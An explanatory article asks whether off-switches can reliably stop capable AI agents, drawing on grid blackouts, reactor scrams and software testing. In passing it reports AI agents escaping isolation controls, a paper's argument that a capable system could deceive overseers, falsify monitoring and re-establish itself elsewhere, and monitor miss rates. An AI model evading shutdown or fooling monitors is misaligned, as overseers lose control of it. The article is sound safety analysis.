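# Can an off-switch reliably stop a highly capable AI system?

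## What it means to switch off an AI system

An off-switch for an AI system, often called a kill switch, is any mechanism that lets people halt the system while it is running. It can be a power cable, a command that ends a program, a cancelled password or a signal to a chip. Other industries use emergency stops widely. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the devices that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions turn hazardous. Off-switches for AI became a political issue in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got past their isolation controls and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and members of Congress introduced bills that would require developers to keep an off-switch.

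People who ask whether an off-switch is reliable may be asking whether it stops the system when someone presses it, or whether pressing it ends the harm. A switch can do the first without the second. For example, a program might stop the instant its owner presses the button, but if it sent the company's savings to the wrong account one second earlier, the money is still gone.

### When unplugging is enough

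The simplest answer to worries about a runaway AI system is that people can always unplug the computer. President Donald Trump has taken roughly this view, saying that we "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This is correct in many cases. If a university group runs a model on one server in its own laboratory, it owns the machine, knows which one to stop, and can end the computation by unplugging it without hurting anyone who depends on it. Large companies have nearly as much control over their own services. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), which urges caution about making kill switches mandatory, notes that AI companies can already build tools to shut their services down quickly, slow the flow of requests or cut off a single user.

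Specialists disagree about how much a kill switch could achieve. Hall interviewed four of them for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, called a local cutoff "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejected the switch metaphor, calling the idea of a single kill switch "reductive" because AI runs on a web of interconnected technologies.

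Baker and Vermeer barely contradict each other on the engineering. Vermeer considers it trivial to shut down a machine whose location the defenders know. They disagree about which case matters for now. Vermeer thinks local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far, while Baker thinks the word "switch" already misdescribes the technology that people want to stop.

Commercial AI is often harder to switch off than the laboratory server, for three reasons. First, it may not run on one machine. Axios reports that strong systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Second, the person who wants to stop the system may not own the hardware. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, observes that today's AI runs in corporate data centres and that companies are slow to shut down systems that earn them money. (The same page predicts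 that a smarter-than-human system would escape before anyone noticed a problem, but this is a claim about future systems and assumes that such a system would have a strong incentive to hide its plans.) Third, other people may need the system to keep running.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at the UK's foreign ministry, lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Its power may grow too fast for anyone to react (rapidity) or without anyone noticing (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure (robustness), people may rely on it (dependence), it may be able to hit back (defence), and it may spread (expansionism). Only some of these properties require anything like a hostile machine. People depend on large banks, and the internet is robust, because engineers and customers wanted it that way. The essay predicts that dependence will be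 the first of these properties to cause trouble with AI, and it counts emotional attachment to chatbots as a form of dependence.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, defines an AI model as a program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little or no human oversight.

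Suppose a manufacturer has handed its purchasing to an AI agent that tracks stock levels, compares suppliers and places orders.

The central part of the system is the model's weights. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes these as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. This manufacturer uses an open-weight model, meaning the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The manufacturer keeps one copy with each of two cloud providers, companies that rent out servers, so that if one provider has an outage the other takes over. The developer controls neither copy.

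A model on its own produces only text or other output. To act on anything, it needs a program around it, often called a harness or orchestrator. This program reads the model's output, finds a request such as "order 40 valves from this supplier", carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of interruption in law and engineering, points out that in practice this is several programs: the orchestrator that drives the model, the connectors through which the model uses tools, and the services those connectors reach. The software uses credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, to access accounts on those services.

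The agent can also delegate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to make one purchase and passes the job to two other purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item. Both stay within their own limits, but the company ends up with two items. The agent's work also involves people: the staff who set its tasks, the suppliers who receive its orders, and the workers whose production line stops if the parts do not arrive.

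### What a stop at each level halts

Feldgoise and colleagues sort off-switches by intervention level, the layer at which the stop acts. The levels range from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts, though they caution that these map only roughly onto the real technology. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out the stop and may not be the developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or blunt. For example, a network operator can block one internet address for a while or sever the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

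Applied to the purchasing agent, the levels look like this.

| Level | Example of a stop | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The manufacturer takes one copy of the weights offline | New output from that copy | The copy at the other cloud provider |
| Surrounding software | Staff end the agent's session or block the harness | The carrying out of the model's requests | Helper agents already at work elsewhere; valid credentials |
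| Accounts | Staff or a supplier revoke the credentials | New orders under those credentials | The agent itself; any account missing from the list |
| Network | A cloud provider blocks the agent's addresses | Traffic on those routes | Computation on the server; other routes |
| Chips or power | A data-centre operator disconnects the hardware | All computation there, including other customers' work | Copies in other buildings |

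Stops further down the table tend to catch more of the problem but also break more that is unrelated to it. None of the five recalls an order that a supplier has already accepted. In the arrangement with two providers, an operator who shuts down the server at one without knowing about the standby causes the copy at the other to start. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes more generally that software engineers deliberately design services to survive someone pulling the power supply.

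Commercial products now combine several levels of shutdown. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The vendor says the stop works even against an agent that tries to evade it.

The right level depends on the incident. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking internet addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require owners to coordinate several broad stops at once.

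### Five conditions for a reliable stop

An off-switch is reliable only if several steps succeed. A person or an automatic device must notice the danger, someone with authority must decide to act, and responders must find the right components. The switch must then work, and the shutdown must leave a safe state, in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does further harm.

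All five have to hold at once. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59 times in a hundred (0.9 to the fifth power). Even that figure may be too high, because the failures need not be independent. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) study loss of control, a term they take from RAND. It means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI well enough, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. They argue that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a stop, falsify the monitoring they rely on and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. A system that did this would cause several failures at once.

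The purchasing agent can cause trouble without such cunning. Suppose a faulty sensor shows that the warehouse is short of valves. The agent orders more, but the reading does not change, so it keeps ordering, and each order is below the amount that needs a manager's signature.

An off-switch needs a trigger, the evidence or signal that causes a person or device to use it. If a stuck sensor makes an AI system keep placing orders, no single order looks wrong, and only the running total can serve as the trigger. *The Law of Stop* describes this kind of gradual drift as detectable, citing a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. A stuck sensor hides nothing, so a cap on weekly spending would probably be enough to catch the problem. Deliberate concealment is harder to catch. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its automated monitor ten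 times on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of them every time and reliably caught only eight.

A purchasing manager who gets an alert late on a Friday may hesitate to stop the agent, because doing so could idle the factory on Monday and the alert may be false. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown can hurt a company's competitiveness and disrupt its operations. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, added that people may have to choose before they have all the information. One remedy is to decide beforehand when to stop a system. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its own training runs and evaluations after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools should alert staff within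 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

The decision is even less settled when a government orders the stop. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds it unclear who would order the shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. An AI system can also obey someone who has no authority to stop it. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

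If the manager decides to stop the system, there are two cloud accounts, a login at each supplier and perhaps some helper agents to shut down. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with large groups of interacting agents, argues that interrupting them requires a reliable record of every process they have started or delegated. The manufacturer may have no such record because nobody wrote one. If an agent makes credentials for itself, people's list would be wrong however careful they were. Colgan and colleagues also concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

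Once the components are found, the stop commands must also take effect. A stop command that the agent must read and act on is only as dependable as the agent. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Nitzberg proposes a keep-alive signal with the same aim, in which a chip stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run. In ordinary software, cancelling a permission may not cancel the temporary session tokens that a service issued because of it, so the agent could stay logged in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a research tool, MiniScope, that cancels both the permission and the tokens.

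By Friday evening, say, both copies of the agent are off and its logins no longer work. Three orders remain. The agent had drafted the first but not sent it, so it is harmless. It had submitted the second and was waiting for a reply. Revoking the credential prevents another attempt, but, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* stresses, it doesn't cancel the original request or show whether the supplier completed it, so someone has to phone and ask. The goods from the third are already on a lorry, and only a person can arrange their return. Meanwhile, nobody is ordering the steel the factory uses every day, which the agent had been doing properly.

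OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* described this problem in 2023, using the example of an agent that someone stops after it has sent two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. It suggested that agents prepare a fallback before they act, in this case a script that would tell the two guests the meeting might not happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* goes further and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. Both proposals are hard to carry out. OpenAI acknowledged that fallbacks become harder to maintain as chains of action grow more complex, and that some might themselves need an AI agent to carry them out. It also warned of systems with no workable fallback, and compared them to the global banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without great harm.

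## What power grids and industrial plants show about emergency shutdown

A power grid stays in service by shutting off small parts of itself. When lightning strikes a transmission line, an automatic device disconnects that line within a fraction of a second, and most customers notice at most a flicker. Utilities have used such devices for more than a century, and investigators have published reconstructions of the worst failures that are accurate to the second. Nuclear and chemical plants have a long record with emergency shutdowns that stop a whole machine.

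### How a grid protects itself

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, in step with the spinning generators of large power stations. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Each line and transformer also has a current limit, above which it overheats, and a voltage limit, above which its insulation breaks down.

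The first defence pairs a relay with a circuit breaker, which is a heavy switch. The relay measures current and voltage at one end of a line. If the readings indicate a short circuit, it sends a trip signal that opens the breaker. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) describes the aim as separating the faulted section from the healthy one, and explains that each protective device has an assigned zone of operation.

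On long lines, relays commonly locate a fault by dividing voltage by current. This ratio, the apparent impedance, is small when a short circuit is close, because voltage falls sharply and current rises sharply. Engineers usually set three zones. The relay trips at once for a fault on roughly the first 80% of its own line (zone 1), after a fraction of a second for one around the far end (zone 2), and after a second or more for one further along the next line (zone 3). The delays give the relay nearer the fault time to act. If that relay or its breaker fails, the more distant one disconnects a larger area instead.

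In an invented example, a healthy line at 200 kilovolts (kV) carries 1,000 amperes, so the relay measures 200 ohms and does nothing. A short circuit halfway along the line might give 15 ohms, well inside zone 1. The engineers have set the outer edge of zone 3 at 80 ohms, far enough to cover the neighbouring line.

Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any single line, transformer or generator leave everything else within its limits. Suppose three parallel lines can each carry 100 units of power. If they share 240 units, each carries 80. But if one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, and both will trip. The rule therefore caps the total at 200. After any loss, operators have to rearrange the flows so that the grid could survive another.

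If the grid still loses more supply than it can replace, automatic load shedding begins. To keep power on for other customers, relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls below fixed values, starting at about 49 hertz in continental Europe, until demand matches the remaining supply. Breakers can also disconnect a region from a failing neighbour, which engineers call islanding. The region keeps its power if its own supply and demand balance.

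The last resort is a black start. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric plants. They power a line, reconnect customers in small steps, and join the separately powered sections of the grid once their frequencies match.

A master switch for the whole grid would bypass every earlier defence and force a black start. It would clear the fault but also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and railways. Protection engineers instead aim for the smallest disconnection that isolates the problem.

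This arrangement can fail even when every relay works exactly as engineers set it. Each relay compares local readings with thresholds set in advance. When it opens a breaker, the power its line was carrying shifts almost instantly to other lines and may push them past their own thresholds. Their relays then open more breakers, and this chain of failures, known as a cascade, can black out a region.

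### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand in eight American states and Ontario, according to the official investigators' *Interim Report* (2003). It began with the failure of alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, at about 14:14. The US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, stressed that the operators did not know the software had failed, in remarks reproduced by Knowledge Problem (2003). With no alarms coming in, the failure looked the same as normal operation.

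The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains why a backup server did not restore the control room's alarms. When the main server failed, the system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians then restarted the main server and saw its programs running, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back.

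Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines sagged into trees and short-circuited, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Their relays correctly disconnected them, and the power shifted to the remaining lines, including the weaker 138 kV network, which then began to fail.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line, another 345 kV route into northern Ohio, tripped without a short circuit. It was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the voltage had sagged. If the voltage on the invented line above drops to 180 kV and its current rises to 2,400 amperes, the relay's reading is 75 ohms. That is inside the 80-ohm edge of zone 3, so the relay trips as it would for a distant short circuit. According to the task force, essentially the same thing happened to Sammis–Star. Relays with similar backup settings then disconnected one overloaded line after another across Ohio and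 Michigan. The task force concluded that these relays were a common cause that sped up the cascade, which spread for about seven minutes after Sammis–Star tripped.

Engineers had added the backup zones so that a fault would still be cleared if one relay failed. On an overloaded grid, the same zones disconnected lines that the region badly needed. Other automatic disconnections helped. Most of New England and part of western New York separated from the failing area and kept power.

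*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the North American Electric Reliability Council's analysis, concludes that the installed protection could hardly have halted the cascade after the Sammis–Star transmission line tripped. The U.S.–Canada task force that investigated the blackout calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about 2.4% of what the region eventually lost, would have averted it. The area had no automatic scheme to cut off customers when voltage fell, and operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, did not know they had a reason to do it by hand.

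People shared the blame with the software. BTW Media points out that the grid was still within its operating limits almost an hour after the alarms failed, and that another hour of missed opportunities followed. The reliability council traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, not to the failed alarm program or the trees. FirstEnergy's staff could still have noticed the trouble by other means, such as the phone calls they received from neighbouring utilities.

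Restoring power after the 2003 North American blackout took far longer than the grid took to fail. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported that some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

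The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 because their voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a 49-member panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind in continental Europe.

The cause was reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line does both. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly varies, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which varies a lot. Halving the current therefore cuts the absorption to a quarter, and the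 voltage rises.

That morning the Spanish grid satisfied the N-1 rule, according to Digital Substation. In the half hour before the collapse, though, power and voltage went through two episodes of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines, and the oscillations died down. But with ten lines reconnected and exports reduced, each line carried less current, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range at that point. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), calls the voltage rise a lesson in the unintended consequences of established procedures.

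Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a solar farm disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected. The times and quantities below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

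| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; 208 MW of small wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
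| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The loss of about 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation thus brought down the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal and cut off every customer on them. Digital Substation puts the total loss at about 31.5 GW, with 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

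Fixed voltage thresholds were a major cause of the mass disconnection in Spain. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, whereas most of Europe stops at 420. Power Magazine reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between normal operation and mass disconnection. Many plants had even less margin because their owners had set the protection to trip below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Bialek notes that the transmission voltage was still under the 435 kV limit when the Granada transformer tripped.

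A threshold can also cause people to miss a danger they are watching for. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reprints a section of the panel's report showing that Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. Under Europe's incident classification scale, a voltage violation counts only after 30 seconds, so this one did not.

Load shedding did not help. With so much generation gone, the frequency fell towards 48 hertz, as Carbon Brief reports, and relays cut off customers as designed. But those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and supplying them had kept current in the lines. Bialek therefore argues that shedding them pushed the voltage up again and caused more generators to trip. WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which reprints a summary of the Spanish investigation, says only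 that load shedding "may have even contributed" to the surge. The panel found that the schemes met their requirements and could not have stopped such a collapse. It seems clear enough that load shedding added to the surge, but less clear by how much, since the peninsula was already falling out of step with Europe when the shedding began.

Connecting more shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, would have helped, but staff had to do it by hand, and only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the moment Spain's grid fell out of step with Europe's. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down.

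The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says the reactors worked properly and blames generators for not providing the voltage control required of them. The panel found that several conventional generators did not meet this requirement, but it also listed the manually controlled reactors, the narrow voltage margin and the rules for renewables among the causes. In April 2026, Spain's regulator opened proceedings against the operator and power companies, according to Bialek.

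Cutting the connections to France did protect the French side. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe. Engineers then restored the peninsula using power from France and Morocco and black starts, in which local plants restart without outside power. Power Magazine lists six Spanish areas, including Galicia and Andalucía, where black starts failed and the neighbours had to supply power. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day, after almost 12 hours, and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m., after almost 16. Failed telephone and radio links at distribution companies and power stations slowed the work.

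### Faults that wait for an emergency

A protective relay rarely has to act, so a defect in it can go unnoticed for years. In the 1990s the engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp gave the name "hidden failure" to a lasting defect that makes a relay disconnect sound equipment when something else on the grid switches or fails. Such a defect appears at the worst time, when the grid has just lost one component and depends more heavily on the rest.

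*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites an estimate that hidden failures cause protective devices to misoperate in 10% of their operations. It also cites a finding that relay misoperations cause 70% of the events in which a grid loses two components together, which the N-1 rule does not cover. The second figure includes all relay errors, from wrong settings to broken parts, but it suggests that double losses result more often from protection errors than from two separate faults happening to coincide.

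*Cascading Failures in Power Grids* compares a relay that trips unnecessarily to an immune system that attacks the body's own cells. Its simulations assign hidden failures to randomly chosen relays, since nobody knows in advance which relays have them.

Neither blackout fits the definition perfectly. The Sammis–Star relay had no defect, because it followed a setting its engineers had chosen. FirstEnergy's dead alarm was a hidden failure, but in the monitoring rather than a relay. The Spanish generators come closest. Their protection had the wrong settings, perhaps for years, and this mattered only once the voltage rose high enough.

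Setting every relay to trip less readily would not solve the problem, because some would then fail to clear real faults. Protection engineers have long preferred unnecessary trips because a healthy grid can spare one line, but a stressed grid can't. One proposal from research on hidden failures is to vary the rule with grid conditions. On an ordinary day, any one of three relays could open the breaker, but when the grid is under strain, two of the three must detect a fault. ENTSO-E's panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal times, before a crisis exposes the same fault in many plants at once.

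### Where a simple stop works

Nuclear reactors have an emergency stop, called a scram, that is close to a real off-switch. It inserts control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, the rods fall in under their own weight within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so the stop works without electricity.

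Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems. Sensors measure a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state if the quantity passes that limit. *The Law of Stop* describes such a system as one of several layers of protection, coming after the operator's response to an alarm and before relief valves and containment walls. These systems are usually designed so that losing power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

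Target failure rates exist for such systems. The process industry's international standard, IEC 61511, grades them by the average probability that they fail when a dangerous condition calls on them:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures per demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If a vessel reaches a dangerous pressure once in ten years and its shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, the system should fail to stop a dangerous pressure about once in 10,000 years. Process plants rarely rely on shutdown systems rated at safety integrity level 4, the highest reliability rating. American studies have estimated that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, called a scram, fails about once in 100,000 demands.

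Engineers can make such claims partly because they test for hidden failures on a schedule. Suppose a shutdown valve seizes at a steady average rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of length T. A seized valve goes undetected for half an interval on average, so the probability that it is broken in an emergency is roughly λT/2. For a valve that seizes on average once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year), that probability is about 0.01 with yearly tests and about 0.0008 with monthly tests. The formula covers one component that fails by wearing out and doesn't account for faults that disable several components at once.

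Redundant shutdown devices can fail together. In February 1983, both breakers that should have cut the current to the control rods at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey stayed closed after an automatic signal for a scram, or emergency shutdown. Either breaker would have been enough to stop the reactor, but both had suffered from the same poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at about the same moment.

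A reactor's emergency shutdown can also work without preventing harm. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. But radioactive decay kept heating their fuel, at first at about 6 or 7% of full power. The tsunami then disabled the cooling, and all three cores melted.

Still, emergency reactor shutdowns, or scrams, usually end well, and the reactor's circumstances matter as much as its control rods. The reactor has a single core in a known place, instruments can directly measure the quantities that matter, and engineers know what the safe state is and how to keep the reactor in it. Society can also do without the reactor for a while, because the N-1 rule requires grid operators to keep enough spare capacity to cover its loss. Operators would find it much harder to decide to shut down a reactor that was a city's only source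 of power, even if it had the same control rods.

### From escalators to AI agents

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez sorts emergency stops into four types. The types differ in what a stop involves, who may order it and what evidence justifies it.

| Type | What a stop involves | Who may order it | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stop (escalator) | A button halts one machine at once | Anyone present | A hazard that people can see |
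| Sequenced shutdown (process plant) | Controls bring the plant down in a set order | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Readings that pass limits set beforehand |
| Networked stop (railway) | Alarms, brakes and signals have to work together | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also assess it | Rule-book signals that reach someone able to act |
| AI agents | Partial stops at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system may corrupt |

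Even on an escalator, an emergency stop can fail because nobody presses the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of one in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. Needless stops are also dangerous, because they can throw people off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for that reason.

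A process plant must also be shut down in the right order. A refinery holds hot material under pressure, and closing the wrong valve first can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The person who spots the hazard may lack the authority to act on it. After a 2012 refinery fire, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. Alarms don't guarantee a shutdown, because operators can misread them. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room operators attributed several alarms to a familiar, harmless problem, and four workers died in a gas release.

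A train that halts safely can still be hit by the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. FirstEnergy's operators had no such rule in 2003, and they took silence from their alarm system to mean that all was well.

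A stopped train also has to stay stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing running to maintain the air pressure. The air brakes slowly released, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

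Perez argues that AI agents combine all these difficulties and add another, because the system may anticipate the shutdown and work around it. He notes that the four types do not form a strict ranking. Not every AI system belongs to the last type. Stopping a laboratory's single server is more like stopping the escalator, and a company that withdraws a chatbot nobody depends on has little to prepare beforehand.

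### How far the comparison with AI goes

The grid's most transferable lesson is about coupling, which means that stopping one component adds load to another. Suppose a provider suspends a popular AI model and thousands of customers' programs switch to a competitor's model within minutes. The competitor then faces a sudden increase in load, as the lines next to Sammis–Star did.

But AI systems can also fail together without passing any load between them. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, warn that shared software, common models and reused data create paths for failure that maps of physical connections do not show. Two hospitals with no physical connection could make the same mistake because they use the same model, and isolating them from each other would not prevent this.

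AI shutdown systems can also have hidden failures. If staff have never used the command that revokes an agent's credentials, it could be broken without anyone knowing, much like a relay that has never tripped. Regular testing should help, but the λT/2 rule assumes steady wear, whereas software breaks when somebody changes something, such as adding an account that the revocation list leaves out. Testing after every change would therefore catch more failures than testing once a year.

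Comparison with the grid often overstates the difficulty of stopping AI, because a program can restart in seconds and a halted model does not overheat. The harm comes from unfinished work, such as the purchasing agent's open orders, and from disruption to whatever depended on the system. AI may also have an equivalent of the black-start problem. Spanish crews needed telephones to restore the power, but some of those telephones needed power themselves. Similarly, a company whose engineers use AI agents to diagnose outages could lose those agents just when it has to rebuild its systems by hand.

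The largest differences between power grids and AI systems are in what their operators know. Power lines obey fixed physical laws, so engineers can calculate where a line's power will go if it trips, and ENTSO-E's panel could simulate the Spanish collapse to see what would have prevented it. No comparable equations predict what an AI agent will do next. Grid operators also know where their substations are, whereas the people ordering an AI shutdown may not know about every machine running a copy of the model.

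In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, whose dynamics, he argues, "cease when systemic coupling is broken". For a system that adapts to the response, he recommends a planned escalation. The distinction is useful, but the Iberian blackout shows that breaking a coupling can also make an accident worse. Each generator that tripped there had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection added to the problem. Designers of a circuit breaker for AI would likewise have to know what the disconnected part was doing for the rest of the system. Gruetzemacher treats cutting power to whole regions as a last resort and warns that the outage could reach life-support equipment.

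A capable AI agent might learn what triggers its off-switch and stay just short of it. Accidental blackouts offer no example of this, because a transmission line cannot learn the current at which its breaker opens and stay just below it. The closest industrial precedent is human sabotage. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to *The Law of Stop*, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

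## Why testing falls behind as interacting parts multiply

Engineers can test a shutdown valve on a schedule because it can only close or stick. An off-switch for a deployed AI agent has to work in whatever condition the agent is in, with any mix of accounts, helper programs and backup copies active. Testing the switch thoroughly would mean trying it in every condition, and the number of conditions grows much faster than the number of parts.

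### Counting the conditions

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has 30 on-off settings, such as whether the standby copy is running or whether a particular supplier's login is valid. Every extra setting doubles the number of possible states, so 30 settings allow 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. At one test a second, trying them all would take 34 years. With 300 settings there are about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

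The tester may not need to try every combination of settings. A stop could fail because of just two settings, for example if the standby copy is running and the revocation list leaves out its login. Among 300 settings there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs and 300 × 299 × 298 / 6 = 4,455,100 groups of three. Those numbers are still large, but each test fixes all 300 settings, so it tries one combination of values for every pair at once.

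### How a few tests can cover many combinations

Three on-off settings have eight possible states. Four tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four of its combinations:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations: off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. Software testers call such a table a covering array, and the method combinatorial testing. The method saves more tests as the number of settings grows. For 300 on-off settings, twelve well-chosen tests cover every pair. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control panel with 34 switches. The switches can be set in 17 billion ways, but 33 tests cover every combination of three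 switches and 85 cover every combination of four.

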